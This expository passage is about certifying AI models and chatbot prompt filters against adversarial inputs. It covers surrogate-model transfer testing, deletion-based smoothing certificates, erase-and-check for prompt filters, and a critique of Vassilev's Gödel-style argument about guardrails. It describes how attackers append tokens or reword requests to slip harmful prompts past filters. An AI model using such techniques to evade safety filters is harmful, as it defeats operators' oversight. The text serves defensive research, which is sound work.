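A company that has to show its model is secure can attack the model itself, but it cannot try every surrogate that an outsider might use. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose testing a varied sample:

1. Measure how similar the available surrogates are to the company's model, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks represent the same inputs.
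2. Choose at least one similar surrogate, with a score of about 0.55 or more, and at least one dissimilar one, with a score of about 0.35 or less. Use more than two in total and preferably at least five.
3. Compute attacks on each surrogate and try them on the company's model before releasing it.
4. Use regression to turn the results into an estimate of the risk.

The thresholds are based on earlier measurements, in which most convolutional networks scored between 0.32 and 0.57. Dissimilar surrogates are included because they may expose weaknesses that similar ones miss.

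Cox and Bunzel report no experiments and do not specify the regression, so nobody can yet tell how accurate the estimates would be. Transfer also depends on more than similarity. Wang and colleagues' benchmark showed that the attack method matters too, so a company that tests with a weak method will underestimate its risk. Still, this kind of test works on models far too large for a verifier, and it concerns an attack that outsiders can carry out.

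### Certificates for text

For text, the simplest budget is a limit on the number of edits. Cullen and colleagues point to existing certificates for sequence classifiers that use such a limit. These certificates can work like randomized smoothing, with random deletions in place of Gaussian noise.

Suppose the system deletes each token, meaning a word or part of a word, with probability p. It classifies what is left, repeats this many times and takes a vote. Let pA be the probability of the leading class A. If an attacker inserts k tokens, the random deletions remove all of them with probability pᵏ, and what remains then follows the same distribution as without the attack. The probability of A under attack is therefore at least

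pᵏ · pA,

and A still wins if this is more than ½. With p = 0.9 and pA = 0.99, the vote withstands any six insertions, since 0.9⁶ × 0.99 ≈ 0.53.

If the attacker deletes k tokens instead, similar reasoning gives a lower bound of

1 − (1 − pA)/pᵏ.

With the same numbers, the vote withstands 37 deletions.

As with Gaussian noise, a stronger guarantee requires hiding more of the input. At p = 0.9 the classifier receives a tenth of the text. That may be enough for a long computer file, but it leaves about two words of a 20-word sentence. At p = 0.5 the formula does not cover even one insertion.

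A simpler certificate is available for the filters that screen chatbot prompts. Suppose a filter flags a harmful request, and an attacker tries to disguise the request by adding up to 20 meaningless tokens at the end. Erase-and-check, which Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, runs the filter on the whole prompt and on the 20 versions that leave out the last token, the last two, and so on. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. One version is the original request, so erase-and-check blocks the prompt whichever tokens the attacker adds.

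This takes 21 runs. If the attacker can insert up to three tokens anywhere in a prompt that ends up 100 tokens long, there are 166,751 versions to check. Erasing words can also cause false alarms. "How do I kill the man in this video game" is harmless, but it looks like a harmful request without its last four words. The certificate covers only requests that the filter would have caught without the added tokens, so an attacker who rewords the request may still get through.

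Rewriting raises a more basic problem because there is no agreed definition of a small, harmless change to text. Adding "not" to "the patient is allergic to penicillin" reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and preserve it. A small enough ε avoids this problem for images, but for text even a one-word change can be too large. Measuring the distance between a model's numerical representations of two sentences does not solve the problem, because the result depends on how well those representations capture meaning.

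People may also disagree about the right response to an unaltered prompt. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, gives the example "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could be a question about history or academic cryptography, or a request for help with an attack. A chatbot's reply also has no single correct wording, so a certificate would have to define which replies count as the same answer.

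Testing a language model's defences against known attacks does not guarantee that they will withstand new ones. In 2025, researchers found that published defences generally failed against attackers who adapted to them.

### A theorem about guardrails

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, argues that no fixed set of guardrails can block every undesirable prompt. Guardrails are the rules, filters and monitors that keep an AI system within its operator's policy. His argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

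Let Γ be the set of all prompts that the policy deems unacceptable. It is infinite, because anyone can make an unacceptable prompt longer by adding harmless words. A checker is a program that accepts a statement only if it receives a valid proof. The theorem says that for every checker there is a true statement related to Γ that no proof can make it accept. In the proof, that statement is "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n":

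1. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, the statement is true for infinitely many prompts in it.
2. Write a program that goes through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs until it finds a valid proof of the statement for some x. It then outputs that x.
3. This program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. If n is large, the program is shorter than n.
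4. If the program ever succeeded, it would be a short program that outputs x, and the statement would be false. So for large n, no valid proof exists.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the theorem. The unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, and a filter does not need to know that length to block the prompt. For example, the theorem applies to a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb", because there are infinitely many such prompts, yet a simple text search blocks them all. Step 2 also assumes that a program can pick out the prompts in Γ, and a filter could use the same program to block them.

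A filter can block every undesirable prompt by refusing everything, so a meaningful limit on guardrails must also consider the harmless prompts they should let through. For some policies, no filter can always reach a decision and get every prompt right. Suppose a filter should block a prompt exactly when it contains a program that would eventually delete a file. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no algorithm can decide this correctly for every program, so a filter that always reaches a decision must block some harmless programs or let some harmful ones through.

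Real systems accept prompts only up to a certain length, so Vassilev adds a second theorem for finite sets of prompts. Its proof has the same weakness, and it also fails if short programs can output all the forbidden prompts, because the chosen statement is then false. Vassilev counts this case as a success because a false statement has no proof, but the theorem requires the statement to be true. For a finite set of prompts, a complete list of correct decisions exists in principle. The real obstacle is that, as Vassilev points out, no organization has the resources to go through every prompt.

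### Continual monitoring and bounded guarantees

In June 2026, after a journal published the paper, NIST announced that the proof supports moving from one-off security to continual monitoring and updating. Vassilev recommends having teams search for new attacks before outsiders find them, updating the guardrails regularly, and planning how to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

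This is good advice even though the theorem does not establish it. People can phrase a harmful request in countless ways, and a filter trained on examples will probably miss some of them. The long record of broken defences, for images as well as text, is a better reason for monitoring than an analogy with Gödel.

The theorem also does not rule out certificates. It shows that some true statements have no proof, but many others do have one. A certificate covers a limited set of inputs, which can make a proof possible. Suppose a classifier reads a prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and an attacker may replace one token. A computer can run the classifier on all 20 × 49,999 = 999,980 altered prompts. If the answer never changes, this proves that the classifier is robust to the attack on that prompt.

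If the attacker may replace two tokens, the number of possible prompts rises to about 475 billion. Testing each one would take a great deal of computation, but bounds like those in the previous section might still cover them all at once. Either proof would apply only to prompts within one or two replacements of the original, so the operator would still need monitoring for all other prompts.
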